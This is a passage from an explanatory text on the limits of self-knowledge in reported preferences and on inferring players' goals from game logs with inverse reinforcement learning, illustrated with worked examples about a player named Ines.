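The newer results are also consistent with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes in the table and placed the two homes in random order. If Ines tended to pick the home on the right, her choices would have been a little harder to predict, but the researchers would not have asked her about it. She could know exactly how much she valued a large kitchen without knowing that position affected her choices.

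Games can influence players in both ways. A menu might list how much gold and culture each building produces and highlight one as recommended. If Ines follows the recommendation, she may accurately report how much she values culture without realizing that the recommendation also influenced her choice.

### When self-image is at stake

Reporting how much one cares about other people can be more embarrassing than reporting how much one cares about kitchens. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett had 71 people choose between money for themselves and money for a charity, and report how strongly they wanted each. If Ines keeps €6 instead of sending the charity €10, but gives up the €6 when the charity would get €14, a euro for the charity is worth between about 43 and 60 cents to her. A researcher can compare that value with the desires she reports.

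*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) describes five experiments with 2,191 people. The researchers compared how much people said they wanted different outcomes with the preferences revealed by their choices. They tested both the motive to help others and motives unrelated to other people. People's reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences.

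The researchers also changed participants' social preferences during the experiment, and the participants' reports changed accordingly. This suggests that they weren't only repeating a fixed idea of themselves, although they may have changed their reports because they noticed they were choosing differently.

The experiments also showed that people whose motives did not match their own standards tended to give biased reports of how much they wanted to help others. For example, someone who thinks she should be generous but usually keeps the money might describe herself as more generous than she is.

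A strong overall correlation can hide this kind of error, because the error affects some people more than others. Suppose Ines and Tomas make identical choices, but only Ines feels that she ought to give more. If her discomfort raises her answer, a researcher will conclude that she is more generous than Tomas when their motives are the same. Similarly, a player who believes that good teammates put the team first may find it hard to admit that she mostly wants kills.

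### Is self-knowledge a stable skill?

In the home and film studies, some people described their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested several characteristics, including reasoning ability, attention and how introspective people considered themselves, but none reliably predicted who was accurate. So researchers can't tell whose answers to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

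Some of the variation must be noise, since each person's score depends on only nine attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether such scores are repeatable. In the first of three studies, people made 14 choices among three imaginary homes with six attributes, then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. Of the 272 people who completed the first session, 239 repeated the task one or two days later. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that their measures of self-knowledge are reliable over that interval, although people may have remembered and repeated some of their earlier answers.

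Their second study found similar results in four areas of choice. In the third, people who did better on some of the measures were more satisfied with their choices. Knowing what they want may help people choose well, but the link could also exist because some people have clearer preferences, which are easier both to satisfy and to describe.

Cash and Oppenheimer kept the task short because a long series of choices is tiring and may push people to decide on a single attribute. This could be one reason why so many of Morris and colleagues' participants, who made 100 choices between homes, did so. But because each attribute had five levels, a full description of one person's preferences requires 24 separate numbers, and 14 choices are far too few to determine them. The statistical method therefore adds information from other participants, which pulls each person's estimates towards the average.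 As a result, someone with unusual priorities may seem to misjudge herself, and someone who just describes typical priorities may seem to know herself better than she does.

### Consistent people who report too much

A person's choices can also vary from day to day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

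Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, an average of 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated comparison differed from the person's usual answer. People changed their answers more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Even a program that knew everyone's usual answers would therefore be right only 80% to 94% of the time on these questions.

Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them, and compared these scores with each feature's importance as estimated from their choices. The gap between reported and estimated importance was largest among people whose choices were most stable. The researchers suggest that these people relied on very few features but reported several as relevant. The evidence is thin, since only 132 people finished all five sessions and the difference between groups was only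 borderline statistically significant. When people ranked the features instead of scoring them, the groups did not clearly differ.

That finding seems to conflict with the accuracy of people who chose homes on a single attribute, but the way researchers measure accuracy may explain much of the difference. Suppose Ines decides every case on years of waiting. When asked to score all eight features, she gives waiting time 3 points, four other features 1 point each, and the remaining three nothing. Waiting time gets 3 of her 7 points, or 43%, when it should have got 100%. Her scores are badly wrong by that measure, but their correlation with the true weights is 0.87 because she scored the right feature highest.

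She may be right to list the others. If she uses them only to break ties, and two patients have rarely waited the same time, her choices will show almost no sign of them. She also had to give one set of answers about sessions spread over roughly eight days. The people with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, so her answers might describe an earlier session better than a later one.

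### From a table of homes to a strategy game

All of these newer experiments made self-knowledge easier than it would be in most games, because the researchers chose the attributes, named them and displayed them side by side. In a strategy game, Ines has to notice that a river will help a city grow or that a neighbour is gathering troops. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has described to them.

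The home and film studies also asked for reports straight after the choices. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate over time, as people forget what influenced them and turn to plausible explanations instead. By the end of a four-hour match, Ines may remember her priorities in the final war better than those she had in the first hour. The analysis in the home and film studies also assumed that people kept the same weights throughout, which is a reasonable simplification for 100 similar choices but not for a long match.

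Choosing a home also required no skill. Anyone who wanted a large home could click on it, and no opponent was trying to stop her. Her choices didn't affect later ones, so she never had to accept a small home now to get a larger one later. In *Civilization IV*, by contrast, where Machado's players labelled their own matches, a player may spend 50 turns building an army to protect the temples she cares about. Even if she knew exactly what she wanted, she could disagree with weights estimated from what she built.

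Some decisions within a game do resemble the experiments. When a city is ready for a new building, Ines can compare a few options whose costs and benefits appear on the screen. A researcher could record a hundred such choices, then pause the game and ask what had mattered to her. If her answer matched her choices closely, that would be a good reason to trust her account of how she picks buildings, but a much weaker reason to trust her account of why she went to war.

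## Why honest answers can be wrong

The people who chose between homes described their priorities while the choices were fresh. Questionnaires about play usually ask something broader, such as how much Ines likes exploring in games, from 0 to 10. She may want to answer accurately and still be unsure. In their 2025 paper on limited self-knowledge, Falk and colleagues worked out that an honest person in that position should usually give an answer closer to the average than their own impression of themselves.

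### Why a best guess leans towards the average

In the model, each person has a true level of a trait, θ (theta), and these levels follow a bell curve with mean θ̄ and variance σ². When Ines reflects on herself, she gets an impression of her own θ, called x, which is right on average but contains a random error with variance σ²/τ. Here τ (tau) measures how well she knows herself. If τ is 1, her impressions vary around the truth as much as people vary around the average, and if τ is 4, the variance of her errors is a quarter as large.

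To be as accurate as possible, she should combine her impression with what she knows about people in general:

*r* = (θ̄ + τ*x*) / (1 + τ)

Suppose the average is 5, Ines's impression of herself is 9, and τ is 1. Her best answer is (5 + 9) / 2, or 7. Few people are truly at 9 or above and many are closer to 5, so an impression of 9 is more likely to be too high than too low.

| How well Ines knows herself (τ) | Her best answer if her impression is 9 |
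|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 5 |
| 1/3 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 |
| Perfectly | 9 |

If everyone's τ is 1, people whose true level is 9 will answer 7 on average, and people whose true level is 1 will answer 3. Differences between groups shrink in the same way. If frequent players like exploring 2 points more than occasional players do, the two groups' average answers will differ by only 1 point.

Leaning towards the average doesn't affect correlations if everyone does it equally. Errors in people's impressions still lower the correlations. The reliability of the answers is τ / (1 + τ), so a τ of 4 gives a reliability of 0.8. When some people know themselves better than others, the answers can also rank people in the wrong order. If Ines is truly at 9 and has a τ of 1/3, she will answer 6 on average, while Tomas, who is truly at 8 and has a τ of 4, will average 7.4.

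### Why stable answers prove little

Researchers often check a questionnaire by repeating it. If Ines gives the same answers a month later, she may know herself, but someone who knows nothing about herself should also give the same answers, because her best guess is always the average. In the model, answers vary most over time when τ is 1.

The table compares three people by the variance of their answers, given as a share of σ², the variance of true levels in the population.

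| τ | Variance over time, same question | Variance between questions | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 8% | 83% | 10 |

The people with the best and worst self-knowledge give equally stable answers over time, but only the person with the best self-knowledge gives clearly different answers to different questions. She might say 9 for exploring, 2 for fighting and 6 for trading, while the other says about 5 for everything. Dividing the variance of a person's answers between questions by their variance over time gives τ exactly. Falk and colleagues use this ratio, with corrections for small samples, to estimate each person's self-knowledge from her answers alone.

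The ratio still works if Ines overestimates how well she knows herself or avoids the ends of the scale, because both habits change the two variances by the same factor. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong number, make her τ look lower than it is. But a mistake she makes every time counts as knowledge, and Spearman's correction for noise doesn't remove it either.

Estimates for individuals are also imprecise. With 15 questions asked four times each, the estimate for someone whose τ is 10 is typically off by about 4.6. Sorting people into two halves is easier. In simulations with 15 questions asked three times, the method put 80% of people in the correct half. Asking 50 questions raised this to 88%, while asking the original 15 questions ten times raised it only to 83%.

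### Counting dots

To test the model, the researchers needed questions with known correct answers, which a personality questionnaire can't provide. They had 297 people, most of them students, estimate the number of dots in 60 images by choosing among eleven ranges, such as 97–103. The images showed 15 sets of dots, each repeated four times. Participants knew that numbers around 100 were the most common, so they could lean towards the average when unsure. They lost more money the further they were from the correct answer. One group saw each image for 7.5 seconds, and the other saw fainter dots for half a second.

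As the model predicts, people overestimated small numbers and underestimated large ones, especially after a brief view. Their answers explained 15% of the variance in the true numbers after a brief view and 35% after a long one. The researchers also estimated each person's τ without using the true numbers. The median τ was 1.45 after a brief view and 3.55 after a long one. Answers explained 40% of the variance among people whose estimated τ was above the median, compared with 11% among the rest.

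The experiment also shows that people lean towards the average, but not far enough. If 7 is the best guess of everyone who answers 7, their true values should average 7. The same applies to every other answer, so a line that predicts the truth from the answer should have a slope of 1. The actual slope was 0.58, which means that when one answer was a range higher than another, the true number was only 0.58 of a range higher on average.

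Overconfidence could produce this result. Suppose Ines's τ is 1 but she thinks it is 3. With an impression of 9 she answers 8, but people with that impression have an average true level of 7. Her answer is 3 points above the population average of 5 when it should be 2 points above, which gives a slope of 2/3.

Falk and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be one reason answers varied more than they should have. Another may be that some people always count high and others always low. Such habits would also flatten the slope, but they would not show up in the estimates of τ, which compare each person's answers only with that person's other answers. In the basic model, answers explain a share τ / (1 + τ) of the variance in the truth. The median τ of 3.55 after a long view would imply about 78%, more than twice the 35% the researchers observed. People's answers seem to have contained consistent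 errors that the method counted as knowledge.

### Self-knowledge and giving

The researchers then tried the method on an ordinary survey. In two sessions a week apart, 740 adults answered 15 personality questions, twice in each session with slightly different wording. They also rated their own altruism and willingness to take risks. For real money, they divided €1 between themselves and a charity for children with cancer, and chose between a lottery and guaranteed amounts. The researchers used the personality answers to estimate how well people knew themselves, and split them into a higher and a lower half.

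| Variance in paid choices that the self-assessment explained | Everyone | Higher self-knowledge | Lower self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and giving to charity | 23% | 36% | 13% |
| Risk and the lottery | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

For altruism, the correlation was 0.60 in the better half and 0.36 in the other, and the personality questions used for the split were not about donating money. For risk, the correlation was only about 0.16 even in the better half, so limited self-knowledge seems unlikely to be the main reason the risk question predicts lottery choices so badly.

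People with high estimates also tended to do better on measures of attention and effort, so some of them may have read the questions more carefully. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the contrast was smaller when the researchers instead divided people by whether they had passed two attention checks. Self-assessed altruism explained 30% of the variance in giving among those who passed both and 18% among the rest.

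Giving each person a single τ is also a simplification. Estimates of τ from the personality questions correlated at 0.44 with those from questions about altruism and at 0.40 with those from questions about risk. Noise in the estimates would lower these correlations, but people may also know themselves better in some areas than in others. *A consensus statement on self-knowledge* (Thielmann, Back and Bleidorn, 2026) reports that a panel of 17 psychologists agreed that self-knowledge is largely specific to one area of life. They agreed less on whether people also have a general ability to know themselves. So a player may know how tidy she is but have little idea how she plays.

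### Asking people how reliable they are

A quicker way to find reliable respondents is to ask people how reliable their answers are. In *Accounting For Individual-Specific Reliability of Self-Assessed Measures of Economic Preferences*, Dohmen and Jagelka (2023) surveyed 651 people aged 18 to 25 twice, two to eleven weeks apart. At the end of each survey, participants rated the reliability of their own answers from 0 to 10. The answers of those who gave themselves high marks both times contained about 40% less noise than other people's. For extraversion, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.89 among people who called their answers reliable and 0.72 among the rest. For willingness to take risks, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65.

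This need not conflict with the home and film studies, in which people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate, because a person can know that she hurried through a survey without knowing how well she understands herself in general. The fastest 5% of participants, who spent little more than two seconds on each question, gave much noisier answers than everyone else. Among the other participants, taking longer made almost no difference. Offering people another €3 made them spend almost two minutes longer on the survey, but their answers were no more consistent.

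Dohmen and Jagelka judged reliability by whether people repeated their answers, so someone who always answered 5 would count as reliable. Falk and colleagues also asked people to rate their own reliability, but compared their answers with behaviour. Self-assessed altruism explained 27% of the variance in giving among people whose self-rated reliability was above the median and 17% among the others. The question separated informative answers from uninformative ones, though less well than the estimates of τ did.

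### Looking good, private scales and other players

So far, Ines has wanted only to be accurate. She may also want to look good, so Falk and colleagues extend the model to make her answer a weighted average of her best guess and the answer she would be proud of. If her best guess is 4, the answer she would be proud of is 9, and she gives the latter a weight of 20%, she will say 5. If only some people shift their answers this way, the results can put people in the wrong order, as with reports of generosity.

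People may give inaccurate answers even on an anonymous questionnaire, because they also want to think well of themselves. The Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), a summary of the psychologists' conclusions, says that knowing one's own faults can be distressing, so some people deliberately avoid learning about them. A slightly flattering view of oneself may even be healthier than an accurate one.

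Some people also give higher numbers than others for the same feeling, as Ines might with the slider in *PowerWash Simulator*. To detect this, Falk and colleagues showed everyone the same circles and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much larger one circle was than another, and how much darker. People who gave high numbers for size tended to do so for darkness too, with a correlation of 0.59. They also tended to rate themselves slightly higher on risk-taking (a correlation of 0.21) and altruism (0.14). Since everyone judged the same circles, at least part of the variation in self-assessments seems to come from how people use numbers.

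Ines's answer also depends on whom she compares herself with. If her friends spend every evening mapping caves, she may call herself a 4 for exploring, although most players would call her an 8. The basic model assumes that everyone knows the true population average. If she instead mistakes her friends for typical players, the model predicts the opposite error. She will overestimate the average and, if she is unsure of herself, lean towards it when judging herself, which raises her answer.

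One proposed remedy is to adjust people's self-assessments using their ratings of imaginary characters in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. If Ines gives a mildly adventurous character a 3 and Tomas gives the same character a 6, a self-rating of 5 indicates more adventurousness in Ines than in Tomas. In the survey by Falk and colleagues, however, self-assessed altruism explained 23% of the variance in giving before this adjustment and only 11% after it. People's ratings of the characters also contain errors, so the adjustment may have added more noise than it removed. Researchers often use vignettes to compare people from different cultures, whose standards may differ more than those of the people in this survey.

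### Ratings against comparisons

Another way to avoid private scales is to ask which of two games a person liked better. If Ines rates the games 8 and 7 and Tomas rates them 5 and 4, both would choose the first. Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Rating vs. Preference*, tested whether people's ratings and comparisons agree.

In their first study, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played 90-second versions of a bug-smashing game on interactive floor tiles. The versions differed in speed and in how widely the bugs were spread. The children rated the fun of each version on a drawing of a thermometer from 0 to 10, and after each pair they said which had been more fun. In 35 of 105 pairs, they gave both versions the same rating but had to pick one as more fun in the direct comparison. For the remaining 70 pairs, the researchers report an agreement score of 0.857. This score is the share of matches minus the share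 of mismatches, so the two methods agreed on about 93% of these pairs. The paper also gives a mismatch rate of 16.6%, which doesn't fit that score.

The children played the versions in both orders. If a child rates whichever version comes second as more fun both times, her ratings don't show which version she prefers. In 48% of cases, the ratings favoured the version played first both times or the version played second both times. With direct comparisons, this happened in 34% of cases. Random answers would give 50%. The ratings significantly favoured the version played second, but the direct comparisons did not.

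Judging by the published figures, the result for ratings is based on only about 21 cases. The second study, in which 36 adults collected tokens in a maze, was also less clear-cut. Ratings and comparisons agreed on about 96% of clear cases for fun but only 81% for anxiety. Order significantly affected the ratings of fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, but none of the comparisons. Across all seven emotions combined, though, order had no significant effect on either method, and ratings depended on it slightly less often than comparisons did (31% versus 35%).

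Players always gave their ratings before making the comparison, so some may have remembered them, which would make the two methods agree more closely. Comparisons also leave out information that a designer may need. A player who prefers the first maze to the second may have hated both. In the study with adults, players could therefore also answer that they had felt an emotion equally in both games, or in neither.

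### During play and afterwards

A player comparing two games has to remember the first after finishing the second, and even rating a single game depends on memory if the game is long. Staewen, Trevino and Yun (2014), in *Player characteristics and their relationship to goals and rewards in video games*, had people play a simple two-dimensional platform game and measured their enjoyment both during play and after it. The two measurements did not always match.

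A player's ratings during a session can differ from her rating afterwards without either being false. Suppose Ines rates her enjoyment at 8 for the first 50 minutes, then at 2 for the ten minutes she spends losing to the same monster. Her average over the hour is 7. If she remembers the defeat best, she might rate the whole session 4. A designer looking for the passage that spoils the game needs the ratings she gave during play. The 4 may be more useful for predicting whether she will start another session tomorrow, because she will decide from memory.

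Asking during play can also change the experience. An interruption may annoy Ines or make her notice that she is bored. After answering 8 several times, she may feel she ought to give a similar answer at the end. Researchers could test for this by questioning one group during and after play and another group only afterwards. If the final ratings differed, the earlier questions would have affected either the players' enjoyment or how they reported it.

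## Why actions alone do not settle what a person wants

Since even honest answers can be wrong, a researcher might prefer to ignore them and infer players' goals from the game log. Computer scientists have a precise method for this, called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from behaviour and searches for the goal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal, such as a high score, and searches for behaviour that achieves it. But players with different goals can play identically if they also differ in skill, beliefs or how carefully they play.

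### From moves to rewards

The method describes a game as a set of *states*, such as where a player is and what she is carrying, and a set of *actions* she can take in each state. The rules determine how likely each action is to lead to each new state. A *reward function* gives every outcome a number that represents how much the player wants it. Researchers usually assume that she cares less about later rewards, so they multiply a reward by a discount rate, γ (gamma), for each turn she has to wait.

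Suppose Ines comes to a fork. If she attacks a camp, she gets a fight immediately, which is worth 6 points to her. If she takes a tunnel, she gets nothing this turn but reaches a ruin on the next, which is worth 10. The value of an action, written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best she can do afterwards. If her discount factor, γ, is 0.9, the tunnel is worth 9 and she should take it. If γ is 0.5, the tunnel is worth only 5 and she should fight, although she still likes ruins more than fights.

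A researcher who has only the log starts by guessing a reward function. He uses the rules to calculate Q for every action under that guess, works out how probable the recorded actions would be, and adjusts the guess to make them more probable. He repeats this until no adjustment makes them more probable.

To turn values into probabilities, he needs a model of how players choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common ones. The simplest assumes that players always choose the best action. Another assumes that they trade reward against keeping their behaviour varied. The third is the noisy-choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

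P(*a*) ∝ exp(βQ(*a*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each action is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all the actions. β (beta) measures how consistently the player picks the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the best one.

### A strong preference or a careful player?

With two actions, the rule depends only on the difference between their values. If exploring is worth *D* points more than fighting, the probability of exploring is 1 / (1 + exp(−β*D*)).

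| | Exploring is worth more by (*D*) | Consistency (β) | β × *D* | Chooses to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Tomas | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Ines has a strong preference and pursues it carelessly, while Tomas has a weak one and pursues it carefully. More choices of the same kind would not help a researcher distinguish them, because the choices reveal only the product of care (β) and strength of preference (*D*).

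The difference matters when the game changes. Suppose the designer adds a toll for exploring that Ines and Tomas each dislike by 2 points. Ines still values exploring 2 points more than fighting, so she explores 73% of the time. Tomas now values it 1 point less than fighting, so he explores only 12% of the time. The researcher could then work out that the advantage of exploring over fighting, before the toll, was worth two tolls to Ines and half a toll to Tomas. He still wouldn't know whether Ines feels more strongly than Tomas about exploring or cares less about the toll.

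Models of a player's choices often include a number, β, for how reliably she chooses the options she prefers. Skalse and Abate proved that a researcher who assumes the wrong β will still correctly rank all ways of playing by how well they satisfy her preferences, provided the rest of the model is right. That ranking is enough for many purposes, but the result depends on β being the same in every situation. If a player chooses carefully from menus and carelessly in battle, the researcher may wrongly conclude that she cares little about how battles turn out.

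The model that assumes players always choose the best action is much more fragile. Ines fights in 12% of her choices, and if she never makes mistakes, fighting and exploring must be worth exactly the same to her. Skalse and Abate found that this model is not robust to any error in its description of how people choose.

### Different rewards, identical play

Even if a player never makes a mistake, her actions leave her rewards uncertain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function under which a given way of playing is optimal. These always include a reward of zero for everything, because every way of playing is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best way of playing unchanged.

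Other changes are harder to spot. Suppose Ines gains 4.5 points whenever she enters a town, loses 0.5 for each further turn she spends there, and loses 5 when she leaves. If γ is 0.9 and she enters, stays for one more turn and then leaves, her total is

4.5 − (0.9 × 0.5) − (0.81 × 5) = 0

The total is also zero if she stays for ten turns or for ever, so she will play exactly like someone who has no feelings about towns. Computer scientists call this kind of change *potential shaping*.

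Chance can hide preferences too. If a chest is equally likely to contain a map or a coin, a player who values the map at 10 and the coin at 0 will open it just as eagerly as a player with the opposite values, because both expect 5 points. If the designer then fills every chest with maps, only the first player will keep opening them.

Researchers can resolve some of these cases by watching the same player under different rules, such as chests with different odds. This works for players who always choose the best action, but it is not enough for players who make mistakes of an unknown kind.

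### What she wants or how she errs

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a *planner* that turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

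Ines explores 88% of the time. She may value exploring 4 points more than fighting and have a β of 0.5. Or she may value fighting 4 points more than exploring and have a β of −0.5, which means that she tends to pick the action she values less. Multiplying β by the value of exploring minus the value of fighting gives 2 in both cases, so both accounts predict the same choices. We can't rule out the second account from any record of her choices, even though it sounds absurd.

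Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot determine what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their actions, a principle known as Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

Any planner and reward function that fit a player's actions together generate her behaviour, so a program that describes both can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some absurd accounts need only a few lines of code more than that minimum. One is that Ines wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she gets a point for whatever she does, and always takes the action with the most points. A sensible account needs many more lines, because it also has to specify where her play falls short of her goals and by how much. Reversing a sensible account, so that she wants the opposite and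 always errs in the opposite direction, adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about absurd and reversed accounts, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias.

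A program that acts on a player's behalf could make serious mistakes if it knows nothing about how she plans. Whatever it does in that case, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its error at least half as bad as the worst possible error.

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and hope that a small number of these would be enough for a program to infer the rest from data. In a game, a researcher might assume that players who reload after dying did not want to die, which rules out the possibility that they were trying to lose. This assumption could be wrong about players who die on purpose because it is the quickest way back to town, but it is much weaker than assuming that everyone plays well. The researcher can also test what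 players know about the rules, or ask them what they wanted.

The assumptions may not have to be exact. In simulations for *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that using the noisy-choice rule for people who were irrational in some other way made the inferred rewards far less accurate. Assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still gave much better results than the noisy-choice rule in many cases. Knowing that a player is short-sighted can therefore help even if nobody knows exactly how short-sighted.

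### How skill, beliefs and habit pass for preference

A player may avoid something she values because she lacks the skill to reach it. Suppose a ruin is worth 10 points to Ines and a fight is worth 2, but she survives the journey to the ruin only one time in ten. Setting out for the ruin is then worth 1 point to her on average, so she fights. A researcher who assumes that she survives as often as the average player, say 60% of the time, will wrongly conclude that she values the ruin at less than about 3.3 points, because otherwise she would have gone.

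If Ines fought the captain because she wrongly believed the captain was carrying a map, the researcher could likewise mistake her false belief for a love of fighting. He would also misjudge her if his list of her options left out one she had or included one she lacked. Researchers have measured this effect with artificial players.

Habit can also look like preference. Suppose Ines has no preference between exploring and fighting, but repeats her previous choice without thinking 95% of the time and makes a new decision the other 5%. A hundred choices then contain about six real decisions. A few of those could easily land on fighting by chance and produce 88 fights. A researcher who treats the choices as a hundred separate decisions will be almost certain that she prefers fighting. Recording her for longer would correct this error, but not if her habit never changes. If she builds walls first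 in every match because she once read in a guide that she should, more matches will only make the researcher more confident that she likes walls.

### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No model of a player is perfect, so researchers need to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Two groups have given answers that seem to conflict.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all ways of playing in the same order. They prove that any error in the assumed discount rate or the assumed rules, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. Their results cover all three common models of choice.

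If the chest is equally likely to hold a map or a coin, a player who values the map at 1,000 points and the coin at −1,000 expects to gain nothing from it, and will treat it like someone who doesn't care about either. A researcher who believes the odds are even could therefore attribute those values to a player who is indifferent to both. If the true odds are 51 to 49 in favour of the map, the same values make the chest worth 20 points, twice as much as the ruin. By misjudging the odds by one percentage point, the researcher has assigned an indifferent player values that should make them run for every chest. Towns cause the same problem when the discount rate is slightly wrong, because the gains and losses no longer cancel out.

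These are worst-case results, so a single bad example is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if it is as implausible as a player valuing a coin at −1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding implausible reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problem, as long as this does not also exclude the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the researcher's model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They could construct such a case for any set of recorded actions, but they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly those actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

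They then proved a more encouraging result for players whose behaviour responds smoothly to their rewards:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the model

The error in the model is the average gap between the true and assumed probabilities of each action, measured by the KL divergence. The number *c* describes how strongly behaviour responds to rewards. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

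The condition fails if raising a reward can make an action less attractive and raising it further can make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that this can happen even in a simple navigation task. In a game, Ines might fight for fun when ruins are worth little to her and run straight for them when they are worth more. If they were worth even more, she might go back to fighting, this time as tedious training for the journey.

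The guarantee is also weaker for patient players, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. If a player is wrong about the rules, the limit on the resulting error in the model grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The actual error may be far below that limit.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on small maps with a distant goal, a nearer stopping place worth 1 point, and lava. Players had a 30% chance of moving in a different direction from the one they chose. Some simulated players underestimated this risk, and others were too impatient. The error in the inferred value of the goal increased gradually as these faults grew.

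They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modelled them as skilled could easily infer the wrong location. The program's estimates improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players closer to how they actually played.

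Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A researcher who wants to know how Ines values ruins, fights, towns and maps has many more ways to go wrong. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared difference between the numbers that define the two rewards. Rewards of 1 and 100 for exploring are far apart by this measure, although a player with no other rewards would rank the ways of playing in the same order under both. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but lead to opposite play.

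The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. A better model of the player will usually give better estimates, especially when there is little to estimate, but without further assumptions, a small error in the model could still cause a large error in the estimates.

### Players who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that a player chooses the same way throughout the log. But people often start a game without knowing what they like. Suppose Ines tries out a mage for her first 20 matches, finds it dull, and picks it in only 5% of the next 80. She has then played a mage in 24 of 100 matches, and looks moderately fond of it. If she keeps picking it 5% of the time, the share falls to about 7% by her 1,000th match.

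In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem mathematically. In their example, a service recommends films to someone who is still trying different genres and has not yet discovered that she likes thrillers. The learner finds out how rewarding each choice was, but an observer sees only what she chose.

An observer who knows only that a learner's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always taking the best action can learn which action is best for her, but not how she values the others. Suppose Ines plays an archer in every match. She may love archers and dislike every other character, or she may like all the characters equally and see no reason to switch. Her choices are perfect in both cases, so no method can distinguish between them.

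If the observer only needs to find something she likes, he can still do well by recommending whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward lost through his recommendations will be at most 1 more than she lost while learning, however long she plays.

The observer can learn more from a player who makes mistakes than from a flawless one, who would always choose her favourite character and never show how she ranks the others. Suppose Ines follows the noisy-choice rule and her estimates of the rewards gradually approach the truth. If she eventually plays an archer in 60% of matches, a warrior in 30% and a mage in 10%, the gap in value between any two characters is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares, divided by β. If β is 1, she values the archer 0.69 points above the warrior, and the warrior 1.10 points above the mage.

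Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who uses these shares becomes more accurate as the learner does. If her average error halves each time her number of choices quadruples, the upper limit on his error falls at roughly the same rate. This limit is loose when she rarely picks some of the options. The proof requires the observer to know β, and the learner to have tried every option and to eventually learn what she likes. Someone who gives up on magic after one unlucky match, and never finds out that she would have enjoyed it, doesn't fit either type of learner.

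### Three years of World of Warcraft

Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Beyond Winning and Losing*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to three years of records from more than 70,000 *World of Warcraft* players on a single server. The records included each player's location every ten minutes, along with facts such as her level and whether she belonged to a guild, a lasting group of players.

The researchers chose five motives from Yee's earlier research and defined a reward for each. For every motive, they trained a program to estimate how much of that reward a player could expect in the long run from staying in her current zone or moving to another. They then looked for the weights on the five motives that came closest to making players' actual moves the best ones available.

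| Motive | What counted as a reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Gaining levels faster than average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones with group activities | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Long sessions and logging in on many days in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |

A weight depends on the units of the reward it multiplies, so the first weight does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that advancement makes up 40% of the average player's motivation. If they had counted guild membership in days instead of weeks, the reward for it would have been seven times as large and its weight would have shrunk.

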